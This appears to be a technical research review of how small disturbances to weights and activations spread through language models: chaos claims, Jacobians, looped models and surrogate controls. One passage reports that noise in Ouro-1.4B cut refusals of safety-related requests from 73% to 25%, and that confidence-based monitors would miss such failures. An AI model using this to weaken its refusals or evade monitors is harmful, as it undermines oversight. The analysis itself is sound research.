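Random noise is also a mild test, because a model has billions of weights and a random direction overlaps very little with the few directions that do the most harm. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction instead of drawing one at random, changes of the same length destroyed every ability, even at the smallest length they tried.

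A model's tolerance to noise can also depend on how long it has trained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of two multiplied matrices, the loss under noise above a threshold eventually rises as training continues. The expansion above suggests why, since the terms E₂W₁x and W₂E₁x grow with the weights that multiply the noise. The theorem assumes noise of a fixed absolute size, so it does not directly cover noise scaled to each matrix's spread.

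### Noise that seems to help

Some random changes to a model's weights improve its score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that such changes are very rare for small models but common for large, well-trained ones. They made many randomly perturbed copies of a model, kept the best ones and had them vote on each answer. This approach was competitive with standard training methods.

Selecting perturbations by their scores can make noise look more useful than it is. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) drew 300 perturbations per model, kept the 20 with the best scores on school mathematics problems and retested them on new problems. At least one still beat the original in 12 of 18 models, and on average 20% of the selected perturbations did. But a perturbation that changes individual answers without changing true accuracy would beat the original on new problems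 almost half the time by luck. Unless the retest required a clear margin, 20% is weak evidence that the selected perturbations improve accuracy.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that most of the benefit of weight perturbation does not require changing the weights. They show with a first-order analysis that small weight perturbations act mainly by shifting the logits. Perturbing a single block produced much of the improvement, and adding a random bias to the logits of an unaltered model did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting.

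Temperature and logit biases can affect hidden states only by changing the generated text. Weight noise also changes hidden states directly, but a better or worse answer is not evidence that those direct changes matter.

### A small disturbance on its way through the layers

Jaca and colleagues perturbed activations instead of weights. They added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt for the 28-layer model DS-Qwen-1.5B, and used greedy decoding so that sampling would not add noise.

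To study the layers separately, they followed a disturbance of a single token through one forward pass. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to its initial size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007 (exact proportionality would give 1), so a first-order description works well at this scale.

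The proportionality broke down for the smallest disturbances because of rounding. In the 16-bit format used, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00049 apart, which matches the smallest measurable difference. The disturbances in the main experiment were close to this limit, so rounding may have contributed to the results. Running an undisturbed prompt with different batch sizes would show how much rounding alone changes the results.

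How much a component grows or shrinks a small disturbance depends on its Jacobian J, the matrix of its derivatives. Jaca and colleagues computed two summaries of this matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the component can stretch a small disturbance. The second summary, ‖J‖²/D, is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by the number of dimensions D. It equals the average squared stretch for a random direction, although they call it the average stretching factor. A value of 2 therefore means that a typical disturbance becomes 41% longer.

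In the MLPs, the spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and the average was above 1 in all but the first few. Both rose towards the end of the network. A formula based only on the size of the weight matrices and the activity of the neurons predicted the average well, except in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens inflated it.

Attention responds to a disturbance in two ways. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, X the matrix of input vectors and W the weights that determine what a head copies. A small change δX gives

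δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W

The first term is the change in where the head attends, and the second is the change in what it copies. Jaca and colleagues argue that the second term only mixes disturbances and cannot amplify them beyond the strength of W, so the first must cause any further growth. Attention was spread over enough tokens for the first term to stay active. Over the whole sequence, the spectral norm of attention exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, N.

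The argument about the second term holds for each position separately but not for the whole sequence. If every position attends only to the first token, disturbing that token by δ changes each of the N outputs by δ, so the total change has length √N × δ. Copying alone can produce the same growth with N, so that growth is not evidence for a nonlinear effect.

Normalisation counteracts the expansion by removing the part of a disturbance that points along the hidden state and dividing the rest by the state's average size S. If S is 10 and the next MLP stretches its input threefold, the MLP adds a disturbance only 0.3 times as large as the one in the residual stream. The residual connection carries the original disturbance forward unchanged. Large spectral norms for attention and MLPs therefore do not determine how fast a disturbance grows in the complete network. These results for single components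 also held in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

### Nothing visible until one token flips

In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start very close together separate exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) exp(λt)

Here d(t) is the distance at time t, and λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means small differences grow. At λ = 0.1 per token, a difference would grow about 22,000-fold in 100 tokens.

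Jaca and colleagues found a different pattern in about 90% of their pairs of runs. At first both runs chose the same tokens, so the disturbance was detectable only in the hidden states. The distance between the two runs' hidden states sometimes shrank during this stage, which gave a negative exponent. Then, at one step, the runs chose different tokens and the distance jumped. After that the texts diverged until the distance levelled off.

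Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs first produce different tokens. It varied widely between pairs of runs. Distances between sentence embeddings, which a separate model computes from the finished text, rose more gradually because each embedding covers many tokens.

A transformer's design explains why the early phase is not exponential. As long as two runs choose the same tokens, the final hidden state of the 500th generated token is 28 layers away from the prompt's embeddings, just like that of the fifth. New tokens don't add layers for the disturbance to pass through, so its effects cannot multiply from token to token. Only a changed token can start a new chain of effects, because it changes the input to later passes.

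The disturbance causes the jump by changing the text. After the first different token, the hidden states being compared are for different words, so they would be far apart even without any disturbance. Running the same text through the model after both versions of the prompt would isolate the effect of the disturbance that doesn't come from the change in text.

Jaca and colleagues also limited attention to the latest w tokens. With w = 1, the runs never diverged. With other very small windows they diverged almost at once, with medium windows they never did, and with large windows they diverged after a delay. They suggest that with medium windows, the disturbed prompt leaves the window before it can change a token.

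The prompt's influence lasts longer than the window size w alone suggests, because each layer lets information travel another w − 1 tokens. With w = 10 and 28 layers, the prompt can still influence a token 252 positions later. The paper interprets the result as evidence that attention carries the disturbance, but the architecture already guarantees this because only attention moves information between positions. The model was also trained without such small windows, so poor predictions with many near-ties could explain the rapid divergence at small w.

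### Recurrence plots and dimension

A recurrence plot is a square grid with one row and one column for each token. It has a mark at (i, j) if the hidden states at tokens i and j are closer than a chosen threshold. A diagonal line of marks means the hidden states followed similar paths over two stretches of text. A perfect loop of ten tokens would give long diagonals ten tokens apart, while unrelated states would give scattered points.

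In the first layer of DS-Qwen-1.5B, most marks were isolated. The last layer had many short diagonals and square blocks. The blocks often corresponded to passages on one topic, and regular stripes appeared when the model wrote numbered lists or repeated a template. Jaca and colleagues compare the short diagonals to those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. However, any text that reuses short phrases would also produce short diagonals, and they do not include the comparison with human-written text needed to rule this out.

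The correlation dimension describes how densely a trajectory fills the space around it. If C(r) is the share of pairs of points closer than r, then

C(r) ∝ r^D₂

for small r, and D₂ is the dimension. Doubling r doubles the number of close pairs on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. First-layer states behaved much like random vectors, while last-layer states followed a pattern of much lower dimension. At T = 0.6, the pattern in the last layer broke down and the first layer changed little. Jaca and colleagues do not offer a precise dimension, because the estimate depends on how they measure distance.

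The length of the recordings limits how large the estimate of D₂ can be. A series of 3,000 tokens contains about 4.5 million pairs, so C(r) can grow by at most that factor. If C(r) follows the power law over a tenfold range of r, it grows by a factor of 10^D₂, so D₂ must be below about 6.7. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context and may be close together for that reason alone, which can also lower the estimate. The usual remedy is to leave out pairs that are close in time, but the formula in the paper includes every pair.

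### Does the word "chaos" fit?

Jaca and colleagues write in their abstract that language models show hallmark signatures of chaos. In their conclusion, they say only that the evidence is consistent with that possibility. They acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and that all their results for generated text come from one small model.

There is also a formal objection to calling greedy decoding chaotic, because Pakniyat's theorem implies that with a sliding window it ends in a cycle, and a truly chaotic trajectory never repeats. But reaching the cycle can take astronomically many tokens, so the theorem has little bearing on a text of 3,000 tokens.

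A more practical test would vary the size of the disturbance. Suppose the disturbance shifts the gap between the top two logits by δ. A token can flip only where the gap is smaller than δ. If gaps below 0.01 occur once in 1,000 tokens, gaps below 0.001 should occur about once in 10,000. A disturbance one tenth the size would then take about ten times as long to flip a token. If the disturbance instead grew exponentially with λ = 0.1 per token, starting at one tenth the size would delay the flip by only ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 tokens.

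The disturbances in the main experiment differ by only a factor of two, too little to distinguish these predictions. Near-ties are the more likely explanation, because the number of layers is constant and the response within them is proportional. "Sensitive to small changes" describes the findings more accurately than "chaotic", which implies a kind of growth that nobody has measured here.

### Jacobians of larger models

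In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also used an untrained copy of OLMo and one from partway through training, which shows the effect of training.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that most affect a layer's output and the 64 output directions in which the layer responds most. The overlap is 1 if the two sets coincide and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama it rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. They describe early layers as mostly rotating a disturbance and late layers as stretching or shrinking it along fixed directions.

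Much of this change comes from the residual connection, which passes every direction through unchanged. Without it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer, and the block's own computation contributed a smaller share of the Jacobian in deeper layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which indicates rotation. This is not evidence that training creates rotation, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has only about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51, real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

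Fernando and Guitchounts's most relevant result for noise is their estimate of how many directions of disturbance still have a noticeable effect at the end of the network. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and computed the effective rank of the product, which is roughly this number. The effective rank is 2 if two directions matter equally and no others matter. For Llama, it was about 436 in the last layer alone but only 6.7 for the whole network. In OLMo, the whole-network value fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. This is a drop by a factor of about eight, not the two orders of magnitude that Fernando and Guitchounts report. Their method kept at most 512 directions of each product, so it may have underestimated the untrained value.

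If these figures hold for ordinary text, most random noise in the lowest layers never affects the output. Seven of 4,096 directions contain about 0.2% of a random vector's squared length, or 4% of its length, although the network may amplify that part strongly. Noise in the top layers is more likely to reach the logits because more directions there affect the output. Fewer layers also remain to compensate for it through self-repair.

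However, the figures come from a very artificial setting. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's activation through a single block with no other tokens in the context, so the token could attend only to itself and its attention weight was always 1. The term (δA)XW, which Jaca and colleagues consider the main source of amplification, is therefore zero. The eigenvalues also come from Jacobians averaged over 1,000 passages. If a layer multiplies a direction by 2 in half the passages and by −2 in the others, the average is zero even though the layer doubles every disturbance in that direction.

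Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between their results and this study's. In both, depth matters, but the patterns differ. In DS-Qwen-1.5B, a disturbance held steady in the middle layers and shrank at the end, while Llama's eigenvalues were small in the middle layers and grew again in the late ones. The two measures can disagree even for the same network, because a layer with small eigenvalues can still amplify disturbances in some directions. Tracking the same disturbance through both models, in full contexts, would compare them more fairly.

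### Noise in models that reuse their layers

Some newer models apply the same block of layers several times before they choose each token. Researchers call them looped language models, where "looped" refers to the architecture, not to repeated text. Because each pass applies the same function, a disturbance could in principle grow or fade from one pass to the next.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In Ouro and LoopUS, the prompt enters once and later passes receive only the previous hidden state, a design the researchers call a carry loop. Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae have re-read loops, in which the hidden state starts as random numbers and the model receives the prompt again on every pass.

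They added Gaussian noise to the starting state and compared the noisy and clean runs after each pass. The table gives the difference between the runs' hidden states after the last pass, divided by the difference after the first. The noise levels vary between models.

| Model | Design | Last difference / first difference |
|---|---|---|
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 9 to 10 |
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 1.05 to 1.09 |
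| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Huginn | re-read | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 0.71 to 0.91 |

Only LoopUS clearly amplified the difference, and the growth was almost linear over 20 passes, again not exponential as in chaos. These ratios are also averages over all generated tokens, including those after the noisy and clean answers had diverged, so they mix the response to the noise with differences between the texts. Comparing both runs on one fixed answer would separate these effects.

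The designs differ much more in their answers. Noise as long as the starting state left Ouro's answers mostly fluent and on topic. At twice that length, Ouro-1.4B refused about 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. The researchers read 73 of its answers that no longer contained a refusal. Only 12 followed the harmful request, and many others answered a harmless misreading of it. At four times the length of the starting state, every carry model produced broken or unrelated text. The re-read models gave answers of their usual quality even at fifty times the length, though with different wording.

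This is an unequal test of the two designs. In a carry loop, the starting state contains the only copy of the prompt, so the noise damages the prompt. In a re-read loop, the noise changes a state that was already random and leaves the prompt intact. Olszowiec and colleagues expected the re-read models to be robust for this reason. The matching experiment would add noise to the prompt that those models receive on each pass.

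The paper is also inconsistent about which tokens the noise was added to. In the main text it is only the last prompt token, but the formula in the appendix adds noise to every prompt token. The loss of the whole topic at high noise fits the formula better, because noise on the last token alone would leave the rest of the prompt available to attention.

At low noise, the noisy and clean runs diverge gradually as the text gets longer, much as in DS-Qwen-1.5B. When the noise had a quarter of the starting state's norm, the Ouro models predicted the same first token as in the clean run for 92 to 98% of prompts. The two runs agreed at 58 to 72% of positions after 40 tokens and at 26 to 48% after 100. LoopUS predicted the same first token in 99.6% of cases, but its runs agreed at only 9% of positions after 100 tokens. Over the first 40 tokens, the relative distance between hidden states rose from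 5–12% to 33–48%, mostly because the runs were by then processing different words.

At high noise, Ouro became more confident as its answers degenerated. The average probability of its top token rose from about 0.8 to 0.88–0.94, and its hidden states varied along fewer directions. Olszowiec and colleagues warn that a monitor that flags low confidence would miss such failures. But they count an answer as broken if, for example, more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats, and repeated text also makes models without added noise more confident. The rise in confidence may therefore come from the repetitive text the noisy models wrote rather than directly from the noise.

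## How to compare the regimes fairly

Heavy noise made the Ouro models more confident, either directly or through the repetitive text they generated. Recording both the intact and the altered model on each model's text can separate direct effects from effects of the text.

### Two models and two texts

The intact and the altered model each respond to the same prompts, which gives two sets of texts. The experimenter then runs every text through both models by teacher forcing and computes the measure of interest for all four combinations of model and text set. The numbers below are invented values of H in an altered block.

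| | Intact model's text | Altered model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Run through the intact model | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Run through the altered model | 0.70 | 0.64 |

An ordinary comparison includes only 0.72 and 0.64, a drop of 0.08. Changing only the text lowers H by 0.06 (top row), and changing only the model lowers it by 0.02 (first column). Here the two effects add up to the whole drop.

If the last value is 0.55 instead of 0.64, the total drop is 0.17, but the separate effects still add up to only 0.08. The other 0.09 is an interaction, meaning that the alteration matters more on one text than on the other. This could happen if the altered model's text is repetitive and the removed heads respond mainly to repetition. The effect through the computation is 0.02 on the original model's text and 0.11 on the altered model's text. Their average, 0.065, hides the interaction, so a study should report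 all four values.

Interactions between two changes are small only when both changes are small. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) splits the error that pruning causes in an attention layer into a change in the copied vectors, a change in the attention weights, and products of such changes. If two changes are 5% each, their product is only 0.25%. Using a different text or removing 12 of 16 heads is a large change, so interactions involving either can't be assumed to be small.

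An interaction can also arise because each model assigns higher probability to its own text than to the other's. Running a human-written text through both models would show the alteration's effect on text that neither model generated.

The two rows must be identical below the lowest altered block, apart from rounding, which gives the design a built-in check. The design also needs fewer texts to detect an effect through the computation, because both models process the same ones. If the two models' values have a correlation of 0.9 across texts, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be with unrelated texts.

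The table has only one row for temperature because there is only one model. Only the text varies, as with reasoning prompts and loops.

### How close published studies come

Berg and Kaiser come closest with their experiments on steering, in which they add a vector to a model's activations. Their two designs together cover all four combinations: text written with or without steering, each processed with and without it. In three of seven models, the effect of steering the hidden states differed detectably between the two kinds of text, a fairly small interaction of 11 to 16% of the effect's size. When they reversed the steering while rebuilding the cache, the model's preference could reverse too, even though the text still supported the original choice.

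Berg and Kaiser measured which of two options a model preferred, not its activation time series, and they did not prune weights or add noise to them. In another experiment, they ran the same transcripts through four training stages of OLMo-2-32B. This varies the weights and holds the text fixed, which corresponds to one column of the table. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also fills one column. It compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and the difference often indicates what the fine-tuning was about.

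No published study seems to have applied the full design to the activation time series of a pruned or noised model, so the design remains a proposal for these regimes.

### Shuffled recordings

Surrogate data show what value a measure takes when the structure of interest is missing. The simplest surrogate shuffles a recording's time points. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) does this with sequences of word vectors and averages the DFA exponents over many permutations. Shuffling changes only the order of the vectors, so the word counts and the vectors' overall spread stay the same. With the short windows of the GPT-2 study, a shuffled series should have an H of about 0.56. Comparing real recordings with that value instead of 0.5 avoids treating every H above 0.5 as evidence of persistence.

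*Priors in Time* (2025) shuffles the activations of language models in the same way. It also uses a less disruptive surrogate, which replaces the similarity between two positions with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. This keeps the general decline of similarity with distance and removes anything specific to one part of the text. The same surrogate would guard against misreading recurrence plots, where a block of similar states can look like a distinct phase just because neighbouring tokens are always similar.

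Shuffling the recorded hidden states shows whether a measure depends on their order. Shuffling the tokens before running the model makes it compute new hidden states, so the result shows how the network responds to disordered text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffles the tokens of 1,024-token prompts and averages over 20 permutations.

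A surrogate is useful only if the study reports the result it gives. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) relates the continuity of hidden-state paths to text quality, including perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The paper states that shuffling the time order made the main coefficient near zero and non-significant, but its table gives a coefficient of −0.55 after shuffling, still significant, compared with −0.96 before. More than half of the association therefore didn't depend on order. One possible reason is that shuffled states still lie further apart in texts whose states are more spread out overall.

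### Surrogates for coordination, meaning and training

M needs a different surrogate, the phase randomisation that Sheheitli and colleagues used on brain scans. It gives the waves in each channel random starting points, which removes any coordination between channels. A value of M no higher than the surrogate's is no evidence of coordination. Phase randomisation is little use for H, because it preserves the frequencies that H mostly depends on.

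This surrogate also tests the comparison between loops and seizures. In a ten-token loop, M is close to zero because the phase differences between channels are constant, and they would stay constant with random starting points too. If the surrogate's M is just as low, the low value comes from repetition within each channel and is not a sign of excessive synchrony.

*A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) constructs artificial text that keeps both word frequencies and long-range correlations. Running this text through a model would test whether a high H requires meaningful text. If this text produced the same H as a proof, H would not be evidence of reasoning.

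*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network with a copy whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social photographs in a dead salmon. The paper similarly analysed a BERT model with random weights on 300 film-review sentences. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests), and a simple classifier could partly predict the answer.

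Running all 75 GPT-2 texts through an untrained GPT-2-medium would be a strict test of Ψ′ and would take little compute. If the regimes ranked in the same order, the ranking would not depend on anything the model had learned. Untrained copies are less useful for measuring damage, where the natural comparison is the intact model on the same text.

### Matching the texts and the prompts

If an index is highest for moderately predictable text, proofs would score higher than both loops and noise even if reasoning has no effect on the score. Matching tests this by comparing proofs with other texts, such as recipes or news reports, that have similar entropy and repetition. The same intact model should calculate the entropy of every text at T = 1, because an altered model's entropy also reflects its damage. Ugail and Howard themselves recommend controls with matched entropy.

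Matching works only where the regimes overlap. No coherent proof is as unpredictable as text sampled at T = 2.5, and the least noisy samples at that temperature would not represent the regime.

The choice of prompts can also make a comparison misleading. Ugail and Howard drew each condition's fifteen prompts at random from a set of ten, with repeats allowed, so a condition used about eight different prompts on average. Treating prompt identity as a random effect means regarding those prompts as a sample from a larger population. This prevents a result that depends on a few prompts from being mistaken for one that holds for reasoning prompts in general.

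For example, suppose the index varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between runs of the same prompt with one of 0.3. The standard error of a condition's average is then

√(0.2² / prompts + 0.3² / total runs)

With ten prompts and one run of each, the standard error is 0.114. Running each of those prompts a hundred times reduces it only to 0.064, while running forty prompts once each reduces it to 0.057. Using every prompt in every condition makes the comparison more precise, because prompt differences that affect all conditions equally cancel out.

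### Where to record, and what to check first

Recordings should cover the last block before the alteration, every altered block and several blocks after them. The earliest recording confirms that the models match on the same text. Recordings from the altered blocks show the direct change, and those from later blocks show whether later components compensate for it. Without these recordings, researchers could mistake an effect of the text for damage, or conclude that damage had no effect when later layers had repaired it. In GPT-2-medium, altering blocks 10 to 13 instead of the last four would leave ten blocks in which to observe repair.

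Researchers also have to check that each text belongs to its intended regime. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of Qwen3-0.6B at about 2.8 bits each and retrained the compressed model to imitate the original. On 200 problems from MATH-500 under greedy decoding, 70% of the compressed model's responses ended in repeated text, compared with 12% for the original. If researchers labelled all the compressed model's responses "damaged", most of that sample would be responses that ended in repetition.

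They attribute the failures to changed tokens, which alter the context of every later prediction. In support, they report that compressed Qwen3 models kept on average 86% of their original score on question-answering tests that require no generated text, but only 27% on MATH-500. This comparison overstates the contrast, because models that solved no maths problems still scored about 35% on the question-answering tests, presumably by guessing. The models kept about 60% of their score above that level, close to the 56% they kept on easier maths problems with short solutions.

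Further training on the model's own responses reduced repetition from 70% to 17%, which fits their explanation better. But this training also rewarded correct answers and, for this model, used a larger teacher, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

For loops, the check should record when the repetition begins, its period and the number of copies. For reasoning, it should record whether the answer is correct. For damage, it should measure how far the next-token probabilities shift on a fixed text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures this kind of shift by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over the tokens of a fixed answer.

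### What each measure can distinguish

The table shows how each measure behaves when the models write their own text, except in the last row, where the text is fixed. The measured values of H and M come from Ugail and Howard, who recorded only below the altered blocks. Duan and colleagues measured entropy and similarity in loops, and Jaca and colleagues measured the effect of sampling on dimension. The measured repetition rates come from the studies of temperature, pruning and compression. The expected entries follow from the definitions or the theory.

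| Measure | In a loop | At high temperature | After damage | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | Measured: falls towards 0 | Expected: rises | Expected: depends on the text | Loops from intact and damaged models |
| Repetition rate | Expected: high by definition | Measured: falls from T = 0 to 1 | Measured: often rises | Loops from intact and damaged models |
| H (reasoning: 0.721) | Measured: 0.672, though some texts may not have looped | Measured: 0.691 | Measured: 0.717 to 0.722 | Long loops and ordinary text |
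| M (reasoning: 0.041) | Measured: 0.039, with the same caveat | Measured: 0.040 | Measured: 0.039 to 0.040 | Any of the five regimes |
| Similarity to the same token one cycle earlier | Measured: approaches 1 | Expected: no cycle to compare | Expected: high only if the text loops | Loops from intact and damaged models |
| Correlation dimension, last layer | Expected: near 0 | Measured: low-dimensional pattern breaks down, at T = 0.6 | Expected: depends on the text | Noisy text and random vectors |
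| First-divergence time | Expected: long | Expected: uninformative, because sampling separates the runs | Expected: no clear direction | Loops and other predictable text |
| Distance between intact and altered model on one text | Expected: 0, same model | Expected: 0, same model | Expected: above 0 from the altered block upwards | Pruning and weight noise |

Only the last measure responds specifically to damage, and it requires teacher forcing. The others can change without any alteration to the network.

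### One index or several measures

Combining measures into one index discards the information that distinguishes the regimes. A text with H one standard deviation above average and M one below has a Ψ′ of 0, and so does a text that is average in both. Reporting the measures separately preserves this information but increases the number of tests. Eight measures and ten pairs of regimes give 80 comparisons, of which about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Choosing one main measure and one main comparison in advance, and correcting the rest for multiple testing, limits these false positives.

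An activation measure should also provide information that the text doesn't. To test this, an analyst could predict an outcome from entropy and repetition rate, then add H and M and check whether predictions improve on new prompts. The regime is a poor outcome to predict, because entropy and repetition rate already separate loops from noisy text almost perfectly. Predicting whether an answer is correct, or whether a loop will begin within the next 256 tokens, would be a harder test.

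H and M have not passed such a test. The loop warnings that De Negri and colleagues obtained from hidden states come closer, because they beat simple measures of entropy and repetition in two of three models.
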